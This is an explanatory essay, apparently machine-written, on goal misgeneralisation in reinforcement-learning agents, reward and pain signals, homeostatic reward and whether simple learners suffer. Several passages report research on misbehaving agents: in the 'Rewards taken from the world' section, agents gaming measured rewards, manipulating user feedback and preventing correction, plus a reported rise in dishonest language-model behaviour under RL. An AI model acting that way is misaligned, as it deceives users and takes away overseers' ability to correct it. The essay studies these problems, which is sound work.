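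### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments on this question in deep reinforcement learning, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO in simple video games, then changed the games so that two things that had always occurred together no longer did. Goal misgeneralisation, a term the researcher Rohin Shah proposed, happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

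In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. This is clearer evidence of a wrong goal than a painful catch in the cue-swap test, because the coin was visible and still worth 10, whereas the catching agent can't tell from its camera that circles have become harmful.

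They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent had apparently learned to look for something yellow, although looking for a line would have earned the same reward in training.

In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had come to seek keys, which were once only a means to reward. A catching agent could similarly learn to keep objects in the centre of its view, even when this no longer helps.

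To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Let $p_{\text{agt}}$ be the path's probability if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary policy. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and yet, on average,

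$$p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$$

In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a calculated probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. This calculation gives a precise meaning to the claim that an agent has no goal, but it becomes impractical in larger worlds.

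### When the critic and the policy disagree

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's value estimates in an actor-critic agent playing CoinRun, since these might show what goal the agent had learned. The critic gave high values to images of the end of the level, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to those values.

They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value a place near the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

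A critic's estimate for a light that warns of pain could also return to zero while the actor keeps dodging. A researcher who read only the critic's estimates would then wrongly conclude that the light no longer affected the agent. Researchers also need to observe an agent's behaviour to find out what it has learned to avoid.

### Changing what the agent learns to seek

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The trained agents found coins anywhere in the level, including places where none had appeared during training.

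More variety doesn't always work so quickly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal was at first always in the top right corner. When they let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So a few harmless diamonds during training might teach a catching agent to look for signs of harm instead of a shape, or they might have little effect.

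*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions can have little effect. Suppose one trial in 1,000 contains a harmless diamond, marked with a visible stripe, that is worth a reward of 1. An agent that avoids all diamonds loses only 0.001 per trial on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a situation and the return it gets, is 1 in the trial with the striped diamond.

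Training that minimises the largest regret therefore pushes the agent strongly to correct the mistake. The paper proves that an agent can end up with the wrong goal when training approximately maximises average reward, if the situations that reveal the mistake are rare enough, but not when training approximately minimises the largest regret. The result doesn't help if the agent cannot tell the two kinds of diamond apart.

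### Crosses, diamonds and rings

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the cue-swap test. Brown and Young trained agents with PPO to find a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross or a blue ring. Reaching it gave +1, and every other step gave −0.1. Some agents had a single goal, while others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more.

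Brown and Young then gave the agents mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They used 276 pairs, with 100 mazes for each, and included a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals. They gave every object a score for each agent, such that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two scores. Scores that are 1 apart correspond to choosing the better object 73% of the time. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the rest, leaving out near-ties. Nothing in training required such consistency. The agents had learned more than a set of unrelated reactions, and a single ranking described most of their choices, which is simpler than the shifting mix of influences one might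 expect from shard theory. But the test changed only the objects, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in a different kind of environment.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. But this seems to depend on the particular features, since an agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Black had the weakest influence, probably because the maze walls were black too. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for yellow in a simplified maze. It also warns that even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object doesn't by itself show a preference for it.

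The agents' earlier training also continued to influence them, as a simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the goal is worth 1.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Blue cross only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

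After the second stage, red is still worth 0.50, although blue crosses were the only goal in that stage. Blue is worth half as much as it would have been without the first stage, because crosses already supplied half of the required value. Brown and Young found both effects in their agents, and reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably. Their full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. A version that considered only the last training goal was clearly worse at predicting the agents' choices.

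This suggests that an agent retrained on painful circles and harmless diamonds in the cue-swap test may keep some of its attraction to other round things. That conclusion is tentative because no object in these mazes caused pain, and touching the wrong one did not change the reward. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used one kind of network, so the ranking of features may not apply to other systems.

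### Inborn signals and learned values

Byrnes (2025) describes a similar separation in people in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In his account, the brain has an inborn reward function that rates pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Experience trains a separate value function to approximate it. People judge their plans with the learned value function, since the reward arrives only after they act.

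His example is an addictive drug. The inborn reward function would reward taking it, but many people refuse because they don't want to become addicted. Some also change how the reward function will respond later. For example, a person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

Someone who refuses an addictive drug could simply be maximising reward over a long period, because a learned value is an estimate of total future reward and addiction brings a great deal of later suffering. Ainslie (2024) argues along these lines that addictions and adaptive choices are rewarded in the same way and differ only in their time course. The agent that runs past a coin is better evidence for Byrnes's distinction than the drug example, because no later reward makes up for missing the coin.

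Byrnes also believes most people mind others' pain because the human reward function includes social drives, such as the wish to fit in with people they admire, though he says nobody yet knows how this part of the brain works. Without such drives, an agent that sees a diamond hit another agent can learn that diamonds hurt and still not mind the other's pain. Similarly, if you watch a man queue for ice cream, you learn what queueing leads to, but this makes you join the queue only if you already want ice cream.

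### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose training future agents on "grounded signals", which are quantities an agent can measure in the world, such as energy use, exam results, hunger or pain. A neural network would combine these signals into a reward that suits the user's goal. If the goal were "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The combination would then change over time according to how satisfied the user was.

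The agent can learn from far more experience than people could judge, and it can discover things they don't know. In a catching robot, the network might weigh catches, contact force and motor effort. If the owner complained about dents, the network would give more weight to force.

Byrnes replies that an agent can raise such measurements without doing what the user wants. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate the user's feedback. He argues that choosing flexibly among many reward functions doesn't help if all of them would make a powerful agent behave badly. Even with a perfect reward function, the agent could learn values that don't match it.

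A mild version of the problem can arise in the catching robot. If the pain sensors cover its hand but not its elbow, it can avoid the penalty by stopping hard balls with its elbow. Its designers would notice and add a sensor. Byrnes accepts that this kind of repair works today, but he expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to foresee a correction and prevent it.

The main dispute is therefore whether people can still correct such agents, and maze experiments can't settle it. The experiments do support his claim that a correct reward isn't enough to guarantee the intended goal. They give less support to his prediction that these agents would be callous, because he bases it on the absence of any social drive in the reward, and the experiments show how hard it is to predict learned goals from the reward alone. Silver himself has said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that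 the proposal needs much more research.

### From a painful diamond to the idea of harm

Ordinary learning can take an agent part of the way from avoiding diamonds to holding that harm is bad. If a shadow always appears on the floor before a diamond lands, the shadow acquires a negative value, and so does a sound that comes before the shadow. The agent can therefore come to avoid things that have never hurt it. Silver and colleagues describe learned values as secondary signals from which an agent can learn further associations.

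Avoidance also spreads to objects that look like the painful ones. Brown and Young's agents sought new objects that shared a colour or shape with an old goal, and an agent trained on painful diamonds may similarly avoid other pointed objects. But generalising by appearance doesn't give the agent an idea of harm, so it might avoid a diamond-shaped cushion and touch a hot plate.

A concept of harm has to cover diamonds, hot plates and ledges, which have little in common except their effects. MaxPain's second learner has a simple counterpart to this concept, because it predicts future pain whatever the cause. An experimenter could test whether an agent uses the concept to make decisions by first teaching it to press a lever that removes a hot plate from its path. If the agent then pressed the lever when it saw a diamond, without practice, it would be treating diamonds and hot plates as members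 of the same category.

Even this category would include only what harms the agent itself. A person who thinks cruelty is wrong also objects to harm they will never feel. Ainslie suggests that people's abstract goals depend on the "legibility" of their proxies, presumably meaning how easily people can recognise the things that stand for those goals. A pain signal is a very legible proxy for damage to one's own body, but nothing in the catching task stands for damage to anyone else.

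### Learning from experience and from hearsay

Language lets people learn about dangers without experiencing them. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad simulated the benefit of learning from others. Their agents forage for mushrooms on a 20-by-20 grid. The agents should eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom has both features, they should eat it, mark the location and return later. The mushrooms' three other features are irrelevant.

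All the agents first learned to eat and mark mushrooms by trial and error, which Cangelosi and Harnad call toil. They also learned to make a call for each action. One group then learned by toil when to return to a mushroom, using its visible features. The other group learned this from other foragers' calls without seeing the features, which Cangelosi and Harnad call theft. The best agents correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms by theft and 44.1 by toil. When the two groups competed to reproduce, the thieves took over the entire population in fewer than ten generations.

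Theft depends on earlier toil, because the calls for "eat" and "mark" are useful only once the agents have connected them with mushrooms. Cangelosi and Harnad compare this to learning what a zebra is from the words "striped" and "horse", which works only if some words get their meaning from experience. In the networks' internal representations, theft also separated the mushrooms worth returning to from the other kinds more than toil did.

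An abstract idea of danger could develop in a similar way. An agent might learn "sharp" and "falling" through painful contact, and then learn from others that sharp things that are falling are dangerous. It could then avoid a falling knife without having been cut by one.

The parallel is limited because the mushroom agents learn from neither reward nor pain. After each action, the training procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts the connections accordingly. A pain signal would give much less information, since it marks an action as harmful without specifying a better one. Pain appears only in the story around the simulation, in which some mushrooms contain a toxin that hurts when inhaled.

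The thieves also have to learn what to do, and they receive the same corrections as the other group. But their input is easier to learn from, because every mushroom of one kind comes with the same call and the irrelevant features are missing. This may account for much of their advantage.

The agents learn categories rather than values. They learn which mushrooms to return to, but nothing in the network represents returning as worthwhile. Warnings can tell an agent what is harmful, but they don't make it care about avoiding harm. Silver and colleagues point out that an agent that understands the word "danger" can avoid negative rewards, but the warning only helps because the agent already has a reason to avoid them.

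### Language models without bodies

Language models seem to challenge this conclusion. They can express preferences, object to cruelty and decline to help with it, although they have no body and have never had a pain signal. If they have values, bodily pain isn't necessary for having them.

Byrnes attributes the behaviour of language models to how they learn. In the first and largest part of its training, a language model learns to predict text written by people, and those predictions then become its output. It can therefore reproduce a person's objection to cruelty without any drive to object. A reinforcement learning agent that observes people only learns to predict them, and can use those predictions to pursue whatever it already seeks. On this account, pain still influences a language model's apparent values, because pain helped form the values of the people who wrote the text.

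In Cangelosi and Harnad's terms, a language model trained only on text depends entirely on theft, but their thieves had learned to eat and mark from their own experience. The mushroom simulation doesn't resolve the separate dispute over whether a system can have meaningful categories without any such experience, because none of its agents learned only from calls.

The objection is still partly correct. Brown and Young's agents had no pain signal either, but they showed consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. If consistent choices are enough for an agent to have learned values, then neither pain nor a body is necessary. If values require more than that, having a pain signal isn't enough for the catching agent to qualify. It would have to pass further tests, such as finding new ways to avoid harm or recognising harm in an unfamiliar form.

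Pain can still affect how an agent's values change. An agent with a pain signal can discover that something it liked has become harmful, even if nobody has written about it. A language model that only predicts text has to learn this from someone else's account.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. Byrnes reports small but increasing amounts of what he calls sociopathic behaviour as this part of training has grown. However, he regards the dishonesty of one such model, OpenAI's o3, as a minor training problem that companies can correct without new ideas. He cites individual examples, which can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. A better test would compare copies of the same model given different amounts of reinforcement learning, using choices that did not appear in any of their training.

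## Where reward and pain signals get their meaning

A pain signal is usually a negative number, but a positive number can serve the same purpose if the alternatives bring more reward. Suppose the agent gets −1 when a snake hits it and 0 at every other step. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, a hit brings +1 and every other step brings +2. Every reward is now positive, but the agent's best policy is still to dodge the snake.

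The same holds for any constant $c$ in a task that never ends, because the return from each step becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(R_{t+k+1}+c) = G_t + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises every policy's return by the same amount, which is 20 when $c$ is 2 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the policies keep their ranking. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either, so the best choice depends on how the reward for a hit compares with the rewards for the alternatives.

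Tasks that can end are an exception. Suppose an agent receives −1 at each step and has ten steps left, while a crash gives −5 and ends the episode at once. Without discounting, carrying on totals −10, so crashing is the better choice. Touching a small bad sphere in Animal-AI could be better for the same reason. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, carrying on totals +10 and crashing gives −3. Carrying on is now better because the constant adds 20 over the ten steps but only 2 to the crash. Whether rewards are above or below zero matters here because the agent receives zero after the episode ends.

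Something other than the number's sign therefore has to connect it with harm. In most work on catching and avoiding, the designer does this. Nothing that happens in Beer's world, for example, could show that he had marked the wrong shape as harmful. The connection can also come from evolution or from a body that can fail.

### Signals that evolution selects

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes Ackley and Littman's world as a grid with food, predators and hiding places. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or a predator kills it, and can reproduce once it has stored enough energy. No formula scores the agents. Those that live long enough to reproduce pass on their genes, with some mutations.

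Each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network rates the agent's current situation, using inherited weights that stay fixed from birth. The action network chooses the moves and learns during the agent's life. The learning signal at each step is the current rating minus the previous one, so moving towards a predator is a punishment if the evaluation network gives lower ratings near predators. Adding a constant to every rating would not change this signal.

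Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Those with learning alone came close, while those with evolution alone did far worse. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) say in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original paper reported no statistical tests and few of its settings. They rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps.

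| Population | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The full system outlived the agents with fixed weights by 170 steps, and learning alone accounts for 109 of them. This is surprising because, without inheritance, nothing links an agent's ratings to what keeps it alive. Learning may help just by stopping agents from repeating useless moves, such as walking into a wall. The short runs also gave selection little time to work, so they are weak evidence of how good an evolved signal could become.

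In the original experiments, the genes for rating food as good varied little across the population early on, because agents needed that rating to learn to approach food. Later generations approached food from birth. The genes for that behaviour then became more uniform, and the genes for the rating began to vary. Ackley and Littman also observed shielding, their term for good inborn behaviour protecting a bad learning system from selection. An evolved pain signal therefore stays connected to harm only while survival depends on it. Once every agent flees predators from birth, a mutation that rates predators as pleasant may do no damage.

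*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separated the reward from the measure of success more explicitly. Its agent lives in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The measure of success is the agent's fitness, which rises by 1 for each step it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The agent learns from a reward that depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A computer tried 3,240 such rewards to find the one that led to the highest fitness.

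The best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 if it was also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty of this kind. A larger penalty could make the agent thirsty less often, but it then drank so much that it ate too little. The search had produced something like an aversion to thirst, although the fitness score didn't include water.

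A second task also shows that the sign of a reward means little. Food sits in two closed boxes, and when the agent opens one, the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best reward for that version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The −0.01 encouraged the agent to open boxes because it was better than the usual −0.05. Agents trained with this reward practised on the empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived.

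The choice of zero point still affected learning. In the food-and-water task, Singh and colleagues also tried giving the agent 0 when it was hungry and a positive reward when it wasn't. Replacing that 0 with a small negative number doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but the best reward function without negative values did very poorly. They suspect the agent explored too little. Its value estimates start near 0, so if hunger brings −0.05, any move it has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't. A reward of 0 doesn't give it this push to explore.

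In both tasks, the experimenters wrote the fitness score and the list of possible rewards. Ackley and Littman used no fitness score, and neither does *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), where agents inherit a reward function from a parent. Their births and deaths depend on age and energy. But a programmer still decides how much energy food supplies and when an agent dies. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) studies rewards that keep changing with the environment, because a fixed reward can limit how well agents adapt.

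### Signals from a body that can fail

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body instead. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. If $h_{i,t}$ is the level of quantity $i$ at step $t$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the drive is

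$$D(H_t) = \Bigl(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Bigr)^{1/m}$$

where $H_t$ is the list of all the levels. An outcome that changes the levels by $K_t$ then brings the reward

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

The reward's sign now has a physical meaning. It is positive when the body moves closer to its set points and negative when it moves away.

Suppose an agent's body has an energy level and a damage level, and the exponents are $n=4$ and $m=2$. The damage is 2 and should be 0. A meal adds 2 to the energy, and a knock adds 1 to the damage.

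| Energy | Reward for a meal | Reward for a knock | Reward for both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 below the set point | 19.7 | −0.9 | 17.9 |
| 3 below | 5.7 | −2.9 | 0.8 |
| At the set point | −1.7 | −5.0 | −5.8 |

Taking the knock to get the meal is a net gain for a starving agent and a net loss for a full one. The same knock subtracts a different amount from the reward depending on how hungry the agent is, whereas a designer who uses a fixed penalty has to choose one amount for every case. Keramati and Gutkin recommend exponents with $n > m > 1$, which reproduce several patterns seen in animals, such as hunger making food more rewarding and other needs less rewarding to satisfy.

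They also prove that an agent that discounts the future and maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, the total reward over a life without end is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it gets the most reward by keeping its drive low afterward, especially early on. Without discounting, the total reward over any period is just the starting drive minus the final one. An agent could then starve for most of the period and recover the lost reward with a large meal at the end.

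The agent also learns to act before its body is disturbed. When rats and other animals repeatedly receive alcohol after a cue, they come to resist the fall in body temperature that the alcohol causes. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learned to warm itself when the cue appeared, because this reduced the fall in temperature. If the alcohol didn't come, the agent overheated. This is a form of avoidance learning in which the penalty comes from the state of the agent's body rather than from a designer.

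The reward signal depends on an estimate of how food or drink will affect the body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and smell provide this estimate before the food is digested. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, and why animals seek saccharin, which has no calories. The estimate may be learned or evolved, and it can be wrong about what the body needs.

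Researchers have since combined this reward with neural networks. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over long periods. In one condition of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent observes its partner's internal state as well as its own. Under the drive formula, the partner's hunger affects the agent's reward only if it also changes the agent's own body. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts such rewards with curiosity bonuses. A body's needs continue to constrain an agent when there is nothing new to explore.

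In their 2019 paper *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building machines on this principle. To address the question of whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, they would give it a soft, vulnerable body full of sensors and the task of keeping that body in working order. They suggest that such a machine could have its own reason to care about what it does, and something equivalent to feelings.

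### Does a vulnerable body give the agent a stake?

One can test this proposal by reversing a signal and checking whether the agent is harmed. Agents evolved with Beer's scoring reversed would touch diamonds and still work perfectly well. If someone reverses the energy signal of a robot that has to recharge itself, the robot learns to let its battery run down and then stops. The energy signal can therefore be wrong about something that happens to the robot, whatever its designer thinks. *Homeostatic Coupling* similarly describes set points as fundamental to an agent's viability and therefore not arbitrary.

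Even in a body that can fail, someone or something still chooses the set point. Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the set points and exponents as free parameters of an evolutionary process. In a robot, an engineer chooses them. The formula works just as well with a set point barely above an empty battery as with one near full charge. The possibility of failure rules out the worst choices, but many others remain, and nothing in the body picks among them. Drives can also go wrong in living bodies. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a proposal that distorted drives contribute to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure in depression, and lead people to avoid things that would otherwise be rewarding.

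The formula also fails to make the agent value staying alive. If death ends the episode without a penalty, an agent that dies suddenly at its set point loses nothing, because staying there would have brought a reward of 0 at every step. A starving agent with no food in reach does better to die at once, since each extra step takes it further from its set point. Adding a positive constant for each step of life would correct this, for the same reason that adding 2 made the crash unattractive. But that constant isn't part of the drive, so it has to come from somewhere else.

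Two robots could have the same body, program and set points, even if one inherited those set points through generations of selection and an engineer typed them into the other. They would behave identically and lose the same abilities when they broke. If the first has a stake because its body can fail, so does the second, and a designer can create a stake. If the stake comes from ancestry instead, a vulnerable body isn't enough. Either way, the claim that only the body can supply a stake is too strong. But vulnerability still gives a signal something to be right or wrong about, whoever set it. This was also true of Ackley and Littman's agents, which could starve if they judged their situation badly.

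In simulated agents, survival may not be enough to give reward and pain signals their meaning. An agent's energy is a number in memory, and the agent dies because the program deletes it when that number reaches zero. The programmer could just as easily make the program delete it when the number reaches 100. By contrast, changing the code can't repair a physical robot's worn joint.

### Does the agent feel anything?

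Having a stake in what happens is different from feeling pain. A plant can die of drought, but most people don't think it suffers. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that simple reinforcement learning agents nevertheless deserve a very small amount of moral concern, probably less than insects.

Tomasik's example is a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving box. Its reward is 0 when the pole is nearly upright and the box is near the centre, −1 when either is a little off, and −1,000 when the pole tips too far or the box strays too far. It never receives a positive reward, and a student may run it through hundreds of rounds in a few seconds. Punishing an animal this way would be an outrage. The program lacks nearly everything that makes punishment terrible for an animal, but Tomasik thinks it has one important part, because the activity of some dopamine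 neurons resembles the prediction errors of reinforcement learning. Even if each program warrants only a tiny concern, the total could be large because people will run so many of them.

Multiplying by the number of runs matters only if a single program's weight is above zero, since a billion times zero is still zero. The dispute is therefore about whether a learning signal contributes anything to suffering when the rest of a mind is missing.

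The shift rule makes it hard to infer suffering from the reward numbers alone. If every round has a fixed length, a programmer can add 1,000 to each of the pole balancer's rewards, making them 1,000, 999 and 0, without changing the best policy. The program used to receive only penalties and now receives none, but it would be odd if this edit ended its suffering. Tomasik accepts the point and replies that happiness and suffering consist of all the responses to good and bad events taken together. He adds that asking whether a very simple agent is happy or suffering may be like asking whether a tree stump is a chair or a table.

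Several findings suggest that a learning signal isn't enough for suffering, and Tomasik reports many of them himself. Changing dopamine levels alters how much animals and people want a reward, but often not how much they seem to like it. People can learn sequences of movements without being aware of it. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, can leave patients able to recognise a stimulus as painful without finding it very unpleasant. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls holds that a reward signal becomes conscious only when a brain has thoughts about it, and a pole balancer has no such thoughts. Tomasik answers that this kind of reflection comes in degrees, and that even a simple program has a trace of it.

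This answer would also apply to much simpler programs. A perceptron, one of the simplest programs for sorting images, receives an error after each guess and adjusts itself to make fewer errors. If any correction by a signal counts as slight suffering, a program that reads handwritten postcodes suffers slightly whenever it mistakes a 7 for a 1. Tomasik raises this case and leaves it open. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd needs to say what else pain requires. Possibilities include wide effects on the rest of the mind, thoughts about the signal, and a living body.

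The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the last of these in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism and that computation alone may not be enough for it. He thinks current AI development is unlikely to produce consciousness, but that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. His view gives some support to Man and Damasio's interest in vulnerable bodies, but it doesn't support the idea that a homeostatic agent is conscious if its body exists only in a simulator.

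These positions require different evidence. Tomasik's best guess is that conscious pleasure occurs when a reward signal spreads through the brain and affects many of its activities, so he would look at where an agent's pain signal goes. A policy trained with PPO usually doesn't receive that signal as an input, so an agent that observes its pain, remembers it and plans around it should be a stronger candidate for conscious pain. Rolls's theory would require signs that an agent represents its own pain signal and reasons about it. For Seth, a machine that had to maintain and repair its own material would be relevant, but better performance in a simulator would change little.

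Avoidance is poor evidence for any of them, since Beer's agent avoids objects without a pain signal. Trade-offs are also weaker evidence than they look. The drive formula, which uses two powers and a square root, can make an agent put up with injury for food only if it is hungry, a pattern that researchers who study pain in animals often take notice of. Experiments on people could be more informative, since people can say what they feel. If volunteers learned to avoid an option because of heat so brief that they reported feeling nothing, a pain signal would have driven learning without any pain that they could report. Rolls would expect such results. Tomasik could still maintain that the part of the brain that learned had felt something, but he would need a reason to believe it other than the learning itself.
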